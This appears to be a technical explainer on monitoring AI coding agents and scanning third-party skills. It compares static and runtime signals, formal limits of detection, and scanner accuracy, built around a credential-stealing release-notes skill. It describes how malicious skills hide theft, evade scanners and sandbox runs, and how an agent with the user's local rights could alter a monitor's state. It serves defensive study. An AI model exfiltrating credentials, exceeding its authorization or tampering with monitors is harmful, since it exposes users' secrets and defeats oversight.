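# Choosing what to observe when monitoring AI agents: static and runtime signals

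## AI agents, their parts, and the signals a monitor can use

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act on a computer, for example by opening files, running commands, searching the web or sending requests to other services. Monitoring an agent means collecting evidence about its parts and actions, and judging from that evidence whether it is doing harm or is about to. The person or program making the judgement has only the evidence collected, so the choice of what to collect comes before the question of how well they judge it. Evidence can come from reading the agent's code, instructions, configuration or weights before anything runs, or from recording the agent or one of its components while it runs.

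### The parts of an agent

The model turns text into text. A program called the *harness* handles everything else. It passes the model its context and carries out its *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a function, a command or an outside service. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes how the harness sends the model the standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, then executes the calls the model requests, as far as the user's permissions allow. The harness returns the results to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer.

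The model usually runs on a provider's server and the harness somewhere else, often on the user's machine. This splits the evidence between two organisations. A company that uses an agent can log its harness and its computers but rarely has access to the model's internal states. The provider has access to those states and to the text that passes through the model, but it cannot directly see what a script did to the customer's disk.

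The word "harness" has broader and narrower meanings. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts tools, skills and the sandbox as part of the harness. A narrower sense that keeps these parts separate suits monitoring better, because they yield different evidence. In either sense, the harness deserves separate attention because updating it can change the agent even when the model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update can change which tools are available, how the agent manages context and when the loop stops.

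An agent acts through its tools. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the company's coding agent has tools to read and edit files, search the web, and run any command that the user could type in a terminal. A list of tools is therefore a poor guide to what the agent can do, because the command line alone lets it do nearly everything.

A *skill* is an installable folder of instructions, scripts and other files that gives an agent a new ability. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, report that several dozen agent products have adopted it since. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which holds a name, a description and instructions in ordinary prose. The agent loads the name and description at startup, the instructions once a task seems to match the description, and other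 files on demand. Li and colleagues explain that when the agent runs a script, the output enters the model's context but the source code does not. So unless the model opens the script separately, its *reasoning text* (the chain of thought it writes before it answers or acts) can contain nothing about what else the script does.

Permissions are rules that allow a tool call, block it, or hold it until a person approves. A skill can also declare which tools it needs, but the declaration takes effect only where the harness enforces it. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code applies this declaration when it authorizes tool use, but that Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the Agent SDK, does not read it.

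The last part is the machine, with its operating system, files and network connections. Here too, the same skill can run under very different conditions, isolated in a sandbox in one product and with the user's full local rights in another.

### When a defender can inspect each part

Li and colleagues divide a skill's life cycle into creation, distribution, deployment and execution. A defender can normally read the skill's folder from distribution onward, and has reason to inspect it again after every update, because an author can change a skill after a user has approved it. The approval carries over to the changed skill because it attaches to the skill's identity, not to a version of its contents.

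During a session, the harness has fixed points where a defender can insert a check. For Claude Code, Anthropic lists events at the start and end of a session, at each turn of the conversation, and before and after each tool call. A check before a tool call can return a decision on the call, and a check afterwards can use the result. Anthropic documents that the harness can also export structured logs of each prompt, model request, error and tool result. *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes logs for Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, that also record which skills the agent used and whether each action was approved by the user, rejected or went ahead automatically. However, third-party skills appear in the log under a placeholder name unless the captured content includes tool details.

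All of this covers only what passes through the harness. A script can start further programs, and *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes that the actions of generated scripts, compiled programs and child processes may be missing from the harness's trace. *Kernel events* fill that gap. The core of the operating system records them when a program opens a file, starts a process or makes a connection. But as *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes, they lack the conversation that would explain why the program took those actions.

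Anyone who holds a model's weights can examine them before deployment. The model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each input, exist only while it runs, and reading them requires what *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) calls white-box access. Customers of a hosted model normally don't have this access, but they can read the model's answers and, if the provider shares it, its reasoning text.

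### Observables, static signals and runtime signals

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a computer-defence research centre called the Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The centre's *Definitions* describes an *observable* as an event, "either benign or malicious", that a network or system generates and a defender can see. Harmless events belong in the definition because they are often identical to malicious ones. For example, a program may open a credentials file for a developer or for a thief. Visibility depends on the defender's equipment, so a connection that no sensor records is an event but not an observable.

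The definition covers only events. For agents, the term must also cover properties of files, such as a suspicious line in a script, which is present before anything happens. A *static signal* is an observable that a defender reads from an agent's code, instructions, configuration or weights without running them. A *runtime signal* is one that a sensor records while the agent or one of its components runs.

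| Part | Static signals | Runtime signals | When to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version; weights, if the defender holds them | Answers, reasoning text, activations | Before deployment; at each model request |
| Harness | Version, standing instructions, logging settings | Prompts, model requests, errors | Before start and after updates; at each turn |
| Tools | Names, descriptions, accepted inputs, source code | Tool calls, their arguments and results | Before connecting a tool; before and after each call |
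| Skills | Instructions, scripts, declared tools, changes since approval | Activation of the skill, commands it leads to, behaviour in a trial run | Before installation and after updates; in a sandbox; at activation |
| Permissions | Rules that allow, ask or deny; isolation settings | Approvals, rejections, automatic decisions | Before start and after changes; at each call |
| Machine | File access rights, network rules, installed software | Kernel events, network traffic | Before start; continuously |

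Runtime signals come from execution and static signals do not, regardless of when a team collects them. A *sandbox run*, a trial execution in an isolated environment, therefore yields only runtime signals, even though it takes place before a team puts a skill to use. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, collect four kinds of evidence from such runs: the actions the agent executed or had blocked, system calls and processes, network behaviour, and changes to files. They keep the agent's account separate from the system's records. For example, an agent's statement that it refused to send a password does not count as an observation of a password being sent.

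### Where the split comes from

The division into static and runtime evidence comes from malware analysis, the study of what malicious software does and how. In static analysis, analysts examine a file without executing it, translating machine code into a readable form if necessary. In dynamic analysis, they run the program, usually in a sandbox, and watch what it does. Analysts alternate between the two. When they see an unexpected connection during a run, they read the routine responsible for it, and when they read the code, they find functions that did not run in the test, perhaps because they required a user to click something. Neither method replaces the other, because malware can disguise its code to hinder static analysis or delay its start so that a test run misses its behavior.

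*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) applied this routine to agent skills. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and narrowed them to 4,287 suspicious ones by matching known patterns and having a language model read the instructions. They then ran the suspicious skills in isolated containers with network capture, system-call tracing and decoy credentials. At least one runtime indicator appeared for 762 skills, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious. The count of 157 is a lower bound because skills without a static match were never run, and each run was limited to sixty seconds.

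The borrowed method is an imperfect fit for agents. Of the 632 vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues labelled in the confirmed skills, 84.2% were in SKILL.md, in prose that has no effect until a model reads and acts on it. Running a skill in a sandbox therefore tests both the text and a model's response to it, and that response can vary between runs.

### Three things a monitor may be looking for

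Suppose a monitor reports that a secret has left the machine. The report leaves open what went wrong, and the remedy depends on that.

Someone may have built a component to do harm. Liu and colleagues call a skill malicious when it shows behaviour such as credential theft or hidden functions and its implementation points to intentional abuse, not a bug. Comparing what a component claims to do with its contents or behaviour is a natural test, since 115 of their 157 malicious skills had capabilities that nobody could have inferred from the public description. The remedy is to remove the component.

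A model can also exceed its authorization when every component is clean, either through its own error or because hostile text on a web page steered it. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code blocks what Anthropic calls "scope escalation." Reading files in advance reveals little about this case, so a monitor has to compare the action with the request. *AgentLoupe* gives the example of an entry in the file that schedules a computer's recurring jobs, which can be judged harmless or malicious only in light of what the user asked for.

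The remaining possibility is a faulty configuration, where nobody intends harm but a rule grants too much access. For example, a harness may ignore a skill's declared tools and let the skill run with whatever the host application allows. Static signals work best in this case because a monitor can read the rule directly. They are much worse at distinguishing negligence from malice. An earlier scan flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky, but Liu and colleagues object that it could not separate malicious intent from developers' mistakes.

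### Counting hits and false alarms

Truong-Le and colleagues tested their detector on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills. It flagged 68 of the malicious skills and 5 of the benign ones.

- *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags: 68 of 80, or 85%. Some papers, *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) among them, call it the true positive rate.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 5 of 60, or about 8%.
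- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 68 of 73, or 93%.

Recall means little on its own. In the same test, an open-source scanner from Cisco, with its optional language-model analysis switched on, also reached 85% recall, but it flagged 40 of the 60 benign skills, which gives a precision of 63%. *Runtime Skill Audit* reports a more extreme case, a scanner variant that flagged almost every skill. This guarantees high recall, but the flags are useless for telling malicious skills from benign ones.

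Precision also depends on how common harm is among the cases. More than half of these 140 skills were malicious, whereas Liu and colleagues confirmed only 0.16% of skills in the registries as malicious, so the 93% precision is unlikely to hold in ordinary use. Precision figures also depend on the unit counted. Truong-Le and colleagues count skills, while the Center for Threat-Informed Defense defines precision over events, and one skill can produce thousands of events.

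### A running example: the release-notes skill

Suppose a software team uses a coding agent, and one developer installs a third-party skill that writes release notes, which summarize the changes in a new version of a program. A legitimate skill of this kind needs to read the project's change history, write a text file, and perhaps contact the service that hosts the team's code. The same machine holds a credentials file with the keys to the team's cloud account. The monitor needs to detect whether that file is sent to an address the team has not approved.

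Any of the three causes could explain it. The skill's author may have planned the theft. The skill may be benign, and the model may attach the file while gathering material that nobody asked for. Or a developer may have set up an upload of the whole working folder and forgotten that the keys were in it.

Before the skill runs, a defender might find these static signals:

- a reference to the credentials file, or to the folder that holds it, in the instructions or a script;
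- a network address that is not on the team's approved list;
- encoded or hidden content with no evident purpose;
- declared tools that release notes do not require;
- a difference between the current files and the version that the developer approved;
- permission or network rules that let the agent read the keys or contact any address.

While it runs, in a sandbox or in earnest, these runtime signals could appear:

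- a harness record that the skill became active, with the tool calls that followed and who or what approved them;
- a kernel event in which some process opens the credentials file;
- a connection to an unapproved address, and the amount of data that went out;
- a decoy key, planted by the defender, turning up in outgoing traffic;
- reasoning text that mentions the file, or an alert from an *activation probe*, a small classifier applied to the model's internal states.

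Most of these signals are weak evidence on their own. A script may open a credentials file because it needs a key to query the code-hosting service, and it may contact an unfamiliar address to fetch a template. Liu and colleagues likewise note that two of their patterns, collecting credentials and sending data out, each have innocent uses. They found the two together in 58 of the 157 malicious skills, more often than chance would predict. The decoy key is the exception, since no legitimate release-notes skill needs to send it anywhere.

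The harness log could well be the least informative record. If a bundled script does the reading and sending, the log may show one approved command that produced a normal set of release notes.

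## Deciding what must be detected and which signals could show it

In the release-notes example, the harm is that the credentials file reaches an address the team has not approved. That description leaves open what counts as the file reaching the address. A script could send the whole file, a single key copied from it, or the same key in encoded form. It could also send nothing from the file and still reveal something about it, by behaving differently depending on which keys it finds. Evidence that shows whether a script does one of these things may not show whether it does another.

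### Writing the harm as a property

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider treats a security policy as a rule that separates acceptable from unacceptable executions, where an execution is the sequence of steps a program takes in one run. One of his examples bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, write the same rule as a condition on the order of steps. With the events of the release-notes skill put in, it becomes:

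*There are no steps i and j, with i before j, such that step i opens the credentials file and step j connects to an unapproved address.*

A program can check this condition, but the result depends on what the team counts as "opens" and "connects". Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep inside it, and that the definition has to include them all. A rule that uses only events from the harness log will miss whatever a bundled script opens, so the rule needs kernel events.

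*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) separates two reasons a defence can fail. The defence may not observe an event that the policy depends on, in which case no detector working from the same events will succeed. Or it may observe the events it needs but lack the computational power to draw the right conclusion from them, in which case a more capable detector could help.

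### What reading the code can settle

Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation, shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can tell correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem applies to whether a script will ever send the credentials file, but not to whether the script contains the word "credentials", which depends only on its text.

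Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives an argument about viruses that also applies to the credentials file. If a checker could always determine whether a program sends the credentials, we could use it to determine whether any program finishes. We would disable the program's own ability to send anything, then add a final line that sends the credentials. The modified program would send them only if the original program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine whether any given program finishes, so no such checker can exist. Running the program and waiting doesn't always give an answer either, because a program that is still running after a million steps may stop at the next one.

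Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, reached the same result more directly. He imagined a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classes it as harmless, so the detector is wrong either way. Leonard Adleman, working with a more abstract definition in 1988, showed that the general problem is harder still, because even a device that could determine whether any given program finishes would not solve it.

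Cohen's conclusion was fairly hopeful for defenders. He held that any particular virus can be caught by some scheme, although any particular scheme can be defeated by some virus. The first claim needs qualifying because there are undetectable viruses, whose copies change so much that no error-free detector can recognise every one. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) sets this second classic result beside Cohen's theorem.

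A scanner for skills will therefore pass some harmful skills, flag some harmless ones, or leave some without a verdict, and its designers can choose among these failures. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate the cautious choice with the rule that a program must eventually finish. A checker can enforce this rule by accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps. It then blocks every program that runs forever, but it also rejects good programs that need 101 steps. Similarly, a team could refuse any skill whose scripts might use the network, but it would also refuse the harmless ones that contact the code-hosting service.

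The theorems don't establish how often a scanner errs on real skills, which has to be measured. They also assume unlimited memory. Evans points out that on a real computer one could in principle determine whether a program finishes by simulating it for as many steps as the machine has possible configurations. That number is astronomically large, so the simulation would take too long in practice.

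Static analysis makes errors, but it covers code paths that never run. Suppose a script uploads credentials only on the last day of a quarter. A runtime monitor has no upload to record on any other day, but a scanner can read the branch that contains it. The scanner also gives its warning before the script does any damage.

### What watching one run can settle

Schneider's monitor follows the steps of a single execution and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. It has no information about later steps or the other executions the program could have produced. Schneider derives three conditions from these limits that a policy must meet for such a monitor to enforce it. Let P(σ) mean that execution σ is acceptable.

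- The policy judges each execution separately. A program complies if P(σ) holds for every execution σ that it can produce.
- A violation is permanent. If P fails for a partial execution, it fails for every continuation of it.
- A violation appears in finite time. If P fails for σ, it already fails for some finite opening part of σ.

Policies that meet all three are *safety properties*, which have the form "this bad thing never happens". Rules that depend on history can qualify, such as access rules under which a program's past actions determine what it may do next (Basin et al., 2012).

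The rule about the credentials file is of this kind, and a simple monitor can enforce it. Schneider describes such monitors as automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as events arrive. This one needs only two states, so it stores one bit about the session's history. It starts in "not yet read", where it allows every connection, and moves to "read" when a process opens the credentials file. The "read" state has no permitted move for a connection to an unapproved address, so the monitor halts the program if that event arrives.

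The rule is stricter than the team needs, because it would also stop the honest skill that reads a key for the code-hosting service and then fetches a template from an unapproved address, even though no key had leaked. Schneider acknowledges that monitors described as preventing leaks actually enforce a stronger rule, which rules out leaks but can also block harmless executions. Runtime monitoring therefore has false alarms too, even with perfect sensors.

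*Liveness properties* require that something good eventually happens, for example that every request for release notes eventually produces them. A monitor can never report a violation, because the notes may still arrive. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor may be unable to enforce it, since halting the program does not keep the deadline from passing. The monitor can still raise an alarm if the deadline passes without the notes, so a team that only wants detection can cover some rules that no monitor can enforce.

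Two further assumptions matter for agents: that the monitor receives every relevant event, and that the program cannot alter the monitor's memory. An agent that runs with its user's full local rights may well be able to write to the files where the monitor keeps its state.

Cohen argued that detection by behaviour is undecidable too. His example was a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, and whether a given use is an attack depends on the input. This does not contradict Schneider, because Cohen was asking for a correct verdict on the purpose of the behaviour, while Schneider's monitor only detects events that someone has already prohibited, whatever their purpose. The difficulty is then to find events that should be prohibited.

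### Comparing static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues compared static analysis and monitoring in one mathematical model and found that monitoring can enforce every policy that static analysis can decide. Their monitor receives the program's text as its first event, so it could run the same analysis when the program loads. Monitoring can also enforce some policies that static analysis cannot decide. For example, no static checker can decide for every program whether it will write to a disk's boot sector, the area that starts the computer, but a monitor can intercept the write.

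This ranking holds only if both methods get the same information. If the static checker gets source code and the monitor gets a version with some information removed, each may enforce policies that the other cannot. This is normal with agents, since a scanner reads the scripts themselves and a harness log may show only the command that started them. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to drop the scanner.

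Hamlen and colleagues also corrected Schneider's earlier account of enforceable policies, which had included some whose violations a monitor detects too late to prevent. In their example, a program signals that it has finished with a shared resource, then uses it again after the service has given it to someone else. Similarly, a monitor that reads network records afterwards can accurately report that a key was stolen but cannot undo the theft, so preventing it requires a check before the connection is made.

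The third method, *program rewriting*, changes a program before it runs. The changed program must always comply with the policy, and a program that already complied must keep its behaviour. Hamlen and colleagues use the example of a file whose existence is secret. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file were absent. No monitor can enforce this, but a rewriter can alter the program so that every directory listing omits the file, without determining whether the original program would have reacted to it.

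For the release-notes skill, the nearest equivalent is to run it in an environment without the credentials file. This protects the keys, but the team may never learn that the skill would have taken them. It also breaks a legitimate skill that needs a key to reach the code-hosting service.

*Proof-carrying code* makes static checking easier. The supplier attaches a proof that the program complies, and the recipient checks the proof mechanically before running the program. With both the code and the proof, a checker can decide some policies that no algorithm can decide from the code alone.

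### Why secrecy takes more than one run

Suppose a run of the skill sends the number 7 to an outside address. The record of that run cannot show whether the 7 reveals anything about the keys, because that depends on what the skill would have sent with different keys. If it sends 7 whatever the keys are, an outsider learns nothing about them, but if it would have sent 4 with different keys, the 7 carries information about them.

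Security researchers express this as *noninterference*. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) describes it as the requirement that an observer must not be able to distinguish between any executions whose inputs differ only in their secrets. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term *hyperproperty* for policies that concern the set of all executions a system can produce. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable executions, and a system complies if all its executions belong to that set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *systems*, each represented by its full set of executions.

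One version that they formalize, observational determinism, reads roughly as follows for a system with executions T:

*For all t and t′ in T, if t and t′ start in states that look the same to an outsider, then t and t′ look the same to the outsider throughout.*

A monitor that sees only one execution cannot check this rule, because the rule compares two, t and t′. A team can test for leaks by running the skill twice on the same project, with different fake keys in the credentials file, and comparing what it sends out. If everything else is equal, a difference reveals a leak. Matching outputs are much weaker evidence that there is no leak, because a third set of keys might have produced something else. A decoy key is a simpler version of this test that needs only one run, but it works only if the key goes out in a form that the monitor recognises.

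Removing some of a system's possible executions can break a secrecy policy, although it can never break a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing among them unpredictably. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that they be independent of the secret. If the system is restricted to always output the secret bit, it leaks the secret, even though every remaining execution was allowed before. A team that narrows what an agent may do therefore has to check secrecy again.

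### Five policies for the release-notes skill

The following policies run from the easiest to settle by reading to the one that no monitor can settle as written.

1. *The installed files are identical to the version that the developer approved.* Static inspection settles this exactly, because it is a question about text and a comparison of two files always finishes.
2. *No bundled script can send the credentials file, whatever input it receives.* Static analysis can sometimes confirm this before the skill runs, because it can cover branches that no test has triggered. For other scripts it will reach no verdict or reject a harmless one. Monitoring can stop each attempt, but a thousand quiet runs do not show that the next one will be quiet.
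3. *After any process in the session opens the credentials file, no process in the session connects to an unapproved address.* Monitoring settles this for each run, because it is a safety property and both events are observable. The team needs kernel events, and a way to tell which processes belong to the session.
4. *Nothing that leaves the machine depends on the keys.* Comparing runs with different keys can refute this, but no single run can settle it. Keeping every copy of the keys out of the skill's reach makes it true without any detection.
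5. *Every request for release notes eventually produces them.* No monitor can find a violation, because the notes may still arrive, and no static checker can decide the question for every script. With a ten-minute limit, a monitor can settle it.

### When part of the program is prose

The classical results assume that a program's text and input determine its behaviour. The prose in SKILL.md does not meet this assumption, because the model's response to it can vary between runs. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, attributes such variation to randomness in the model, plans that depend on circumstances, and changes in which tools are available.

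Hamlen and colleagues use a model that puts everything a program learns only while running on an input tape, and an agent can still fit into it. The harness and scripts are the program, and the language model's replies are part of its input. The static question is then whether any possible reply could make the agent send the credentials. If the agent has an unrestricted command line and open network access, the answer is yes for every skill, so it can't separate harmless skills from malicious ones. The question becomes informative again when permissions are narrow, because if the isolation settings really do keep the file out of reach, no reply can change that. Static signals from the configuration therefore support firmer conclusions than those from the prose.

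Alternatively, one can count the model as part of the program. This removes the problem of undecidability, because a single pass through a model is a finite calculation on an input of limited length, but there are far too many possible inputs to search. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) write that model checking, a method that explores every transition a system can make, assumes well-defined transition rules that language-model agents lack. They instead generate test scenarios from written regulations, which provides statistical evidence but no guarantee. In their pilot, these scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around typical users.

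Schneider's result is less affected by the change, because a monitor does not need to know how a step came about. A connection to an unapproved address is the same event whether a script or a model chose it. Tuan and Sanyal define compliance in this form, as a set of conditions that must hold at every step of a run. One of their example conditions is that a banking agent never tells a customer about a report of suspicious activity filed on them. This is still a safety property, but enforcing it requires judging what a message means. Hamlen and colleagues require a test that always gives the correct answer for a finite record, and a language model used to enforce this condition will sometimes misjudge a message.

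In a secrecy test, one difference between two runs with different keys no longer proves a leak, because the model may just have happened to word something differently. The team has to repeat the test many times with each set of keys and compare the patterns. Similarly, no single session can confirm or refute a target such as "fewer than one session in a thousand exceeds the user's authorization", just as no single execution can confirm or refute Clarkson and Schneider's example of a limit on average response time across all executions.

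Rewriting works on the software around the model but not on the written instructions the model reads. A line in SKILL.md telling the model not to use the credentials does not meet the requirement that the changed program always comply, because the model may not follow it. Removing the credentials file from the environment does not depend on the model following an instruction.

The classical theory helps least when nobody can write the policy down in advance. Mirto and colleagues note that goals such as "use tools safely" are partial and depend on context. A team can turn parts of these goals into fixed rules, such as a list of approved addresses or of files that must never leave the machine. For the rest, a person or another model has to compare the agent's action with the user's request.

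## Inspecting code, instructions and configuration before the agent runs

Before a team installs the release-notes skill, a scanner can read everything in its folder, including the prose in SKILL.md, the scripts and the templates. Scanning methods differ mainly in how much of that material they interpret. The simplest match text, while the most elaborate give the whole folder to a language model and ask what its contents would lead an agent to do. A team can also inspect the configuration of the agent that will run the skill, which provides different information from the skill's own files.

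### Matching patterns and parsing code

A *pattern rule* describes text that often appears in attacks. Many rules are regular expressions, which compactly describe sets of strings. YARA, a rule format from malware research, can use logical conditions to combine text strings, byte sequences and regular expressions. The scanner checks files against these rules and returns alerts, which typically give the matching rule, the file and a severity.

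Liu and colleagues used 14 patterns in their first pass over the registries. The pattern for collecting credentials matches scripts that fetch a stored value with a name like "key", "token" or "secret". The pattern for sending data out matches requests to an outside address. A legitimate release-notes script that logs in to the code-hosting service would match both.

Many false alarms have mundane causes. Liu and colleagues examined false alarms from Cisco's scanner and found that its code injection rule flagged any call to something named "compile", including Python's `re.compile()`, a harmless function that prepares a text search. Example commands in documentation and made-up keys in test files triggered credential alerts. The researchers put the scanner's precision at 1.1% at most, even assuming it missed nothing.

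Such figures depend heavily on what counts as malicious. Liu and colleagues confirmed only 3.7% of the candidates from their own static pass, a poor result by the same standard. But two researchers reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and classed 93.2% as dormant malware that a sixty-second run had not triggered. If they were right, most of the static alerts were correct and the sandbox missed the malware. Other evidence, described below, suggests that most flagged skills are harmless, so the precision of these rules on real registries is unsettled.

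A *syntax-tree check* avoids some of the mundane errors. It parses a script into a tree of function calls, assignments and conditions, then applies its rules to the tree, so it can distinguish `re.compile()` from the built-in function that compiles code, and a command from a comment that mentions it. The check doesn't help with SKILL.md, because prose has no such tree. Scanners usually combine the two methods. Truong-Le and colleagues describe SkillSieve, a scanner that runs pattern and syntax-tree checks on every skill and sends only the suspicious ones to a language model.

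### Following data through the code

*Data-flow analysis* determines whether a value read at one point in a program can reach another point. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) looks for sequences of three steps: a source such as a credentials file, a transformation such as encoding, and a destination such as a web request. This is a static form of *taint tracking*, which labels sensitive data and follows it through the program. A path through the code is much more informative than separate alerts for the file read and the web request. A release-notes script might open the credentials file in one place and fetch a template in another, and data-flow analysis can show whether the contents of the file end up in the request.

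Even a complete path doesn't prove theft, because a legitimate login produces one too. In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) tested a looser rule on public agent repositories. The rule looked for a component with access to credentials linked to a component with access to the network. It flagged six repositories, but none contained the leak it was meant to find. Five used a key with the service that had issued it. In the sixth, the rule mistook code that counts tokens, the units of text a model processes, for code that handles secret tokens. A list of approved destinations for each key would have prevented the first five false alarms.

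### Comparing the stated purpose with the contents

A scanner can also check a skill's description against what its code can do. Chen and colleagues include this comparison in SkillsMetric but give it the lowest weight of their five checks, because developers of benign skills describe capabilities so inconsistently that the signal is noisy.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, extended the comparison to the software project around a skill. They collected 238,180 skills, then took a sample that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had rated risky. A language model judged whether each skill fitted the documentation and code of its GitHub project. Only 15 of 2,887 skill-project pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and considered all of them benign.

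This is good evidence against trusting raw flag rates, but a poor estimate of how many skills are malicious. The 15 cases are skills that fit a suspicious-looking project, so they would not include a harmful skill slipped into a respectable one. The sample also leaves out ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest flag rates, because its skills have no surrounding GitHub project. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also build a harmless-looking project around a skill. The check costs only about one cent per skill.

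### Having a model read the whole package

A language model can read the instructions and scripts together and judge what they would cause an agent to do. Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentTrap* on 91 malicious and 50 benign tasks, each with installed skills. They asked GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, whether the files implied unsafe behaviour during an ordinary user request. It flagged the files for 80 of the malicious tasks and 2 of the benign ones. The strongest scanner from other work, which also uses a language model, flagged 50 malicious and 4 benign.

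Zhuang and colleagues had an advantage on their own test because they built 81 of the 91 malicious tasks themselves, by adding harmful steps to popular benign skills. They also wrote the model's instructions from reports of real attacks and their own experts' analysis of plausible ones. Results elsewhere are weaker. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave a system of language models only the contents of a skill, it caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of 60 benign ones. Adding runtime evidence improved its results.

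Teams can also train a classifier on labelled examples. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MaliciousSkillBench*, merged public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills and trained three text classifiers on it. They scored each classifier by Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results. The best classifier, which uses word frequencies, scored 0.932 when the test skills came from the same collections as the training skills. Its score fell to 0.665 on collections not used in training, where it caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones.

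This is probably because each collection has its own writing style, method of producing attacks and labelling policy, and a classifier can learn these instead of the signs of harm. Wang and colleagues also found 34 cases in which the same content had conflicting labels. A high score on a random split of one dataset is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will work on the next skill a team downloads.

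### Attacks that leave structure and attacks that depend on meaning

SkillsMetric combines five checks into a score from 0 to 100, which makes it possible to trace why some attacks escape. With each check scaled to 100, the formula is:

*S = 0.15 × patterns + 0.20 × statistics + 0.30 × data flow + 0.15 × imports + 0.10 × mismatch + bonus*

The statistical check looks for byte distributions that are unusual in benign skills, which encoded or encrypted content tends to have. The import check looks for unusual combinations of software libraries. The bonus is 5 points if two independent checks respond and 10 if three or more do. The scanner flags a skill at 25 points, so only the data flow check can flag a skill on its own. A skill with the highest possible pattern score and no other points would get 15 points and pass.

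Chen and colleagues tested the scanner on 2,000 benign skills and 266 malicious ones that they had made, mostly by inserting attacks into real skills. It caught 166 of the malicious skills, or 62%. It did best on attacks with a recognisable structure. For example, it caught 26 of the 28 that sent data out. It caught 5 of the 12 that tried to manipulate the agent through prose, and those 5 contained code blocks that triggered the pattern rules.

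It caught none of the 11 skills that destroyed files on the user's machine. These were written in code, but they used ordinary commands for deleting files or changing access rights, which legitimate cleanup scripts also use. Whether a deletion is an attack depends on which folder it removes and whether the user wanted that, and none of the five checks covers either. Attacks written in code can therefore be hard to catch too, as well as those written in prose. The rates for individual attacks are rough because some had so few examples, but the reason it missed file destruction would apply to a larger sample too.

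The same scanner flagged 2,414 of 138,133 real skills (1.75%). It read only SKILL.md in that scan, so it would have missed anything in the scripts. Chen and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring skills and found that most were legitimate security tools, which contain dangerous-looking commands because of the work they do. The scanner's precision on the labelled set is also unclear. The paper reports 63.4% for a single run and 89.4% for cross-validation, which averages over several splits of the data, at nearly the same recall. On 2,000 benign skills, those figures correspond to about 96 and about 20 false alarms.

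### How scanners compare on labelled skills

Two of these studies ran existing scanners on skills with known labels. Their results for the same product can differ sharply.

| Scanner | Tested by | Malicious flagged | Benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, static rules | Zhuang and colleagues | 26 of 91 | 5 of 50 |
| SkillScan, with language model | Zhuang and colleagues | 50 of 91 | 4 of 50 |
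| VirusTotal | Zhuang and colleagues | 0 of 91 | 0 of 50 |
| Cisco, default settings | Truong-Le and colleagues | 73 of 80 | 33 of 60 |
| YARA rule collections | Truong-Le and colleagues | 73 of 80 | 49 of 60 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | Truong-Le and colleagues | 26 of 80 | 17 of 60 |

Cisco's scanner caught 29% of the malicious packages in Zhuang and colleagues' test and 91% in Truong-Le and colleagues' test. Part of the gap may come from the decision rule, since Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as malicious after a single alert, which raises the figures in both columns. The attacks also differed. Zhuang and colleagues spread theirs over 16 kinds of harm and hid many of them in steps that look like normal work, while Truong-Le and colleagues used two existing collections of malicious skills. A scanner's recall is hard to interpret without a description of the attacks used to test it.

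VirusTotal, a service that checks uploaded files with many antivirus engines, flagged none of the packages that Zhuang and colleagues submitted. They suggest this is because antivirus signatures depend on known files, addresses and byte patterns, while these attacks lie in the meaning of a workflow. However, Holzbauer and colleagues report that VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. Neither study explains the difference, so a team should test the exact service and type of upload it plans to use.

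Truong-Le and colleagues report false positive rates of 55% for Cisco's default settings and 82% for YARA. A few of the skills counted as false positives may be malicious, because two thirds of the skills labelled benign in their full collection came from a curated public list that nobody had independently checked for malicious skills.

### Why counting alerts works so badly

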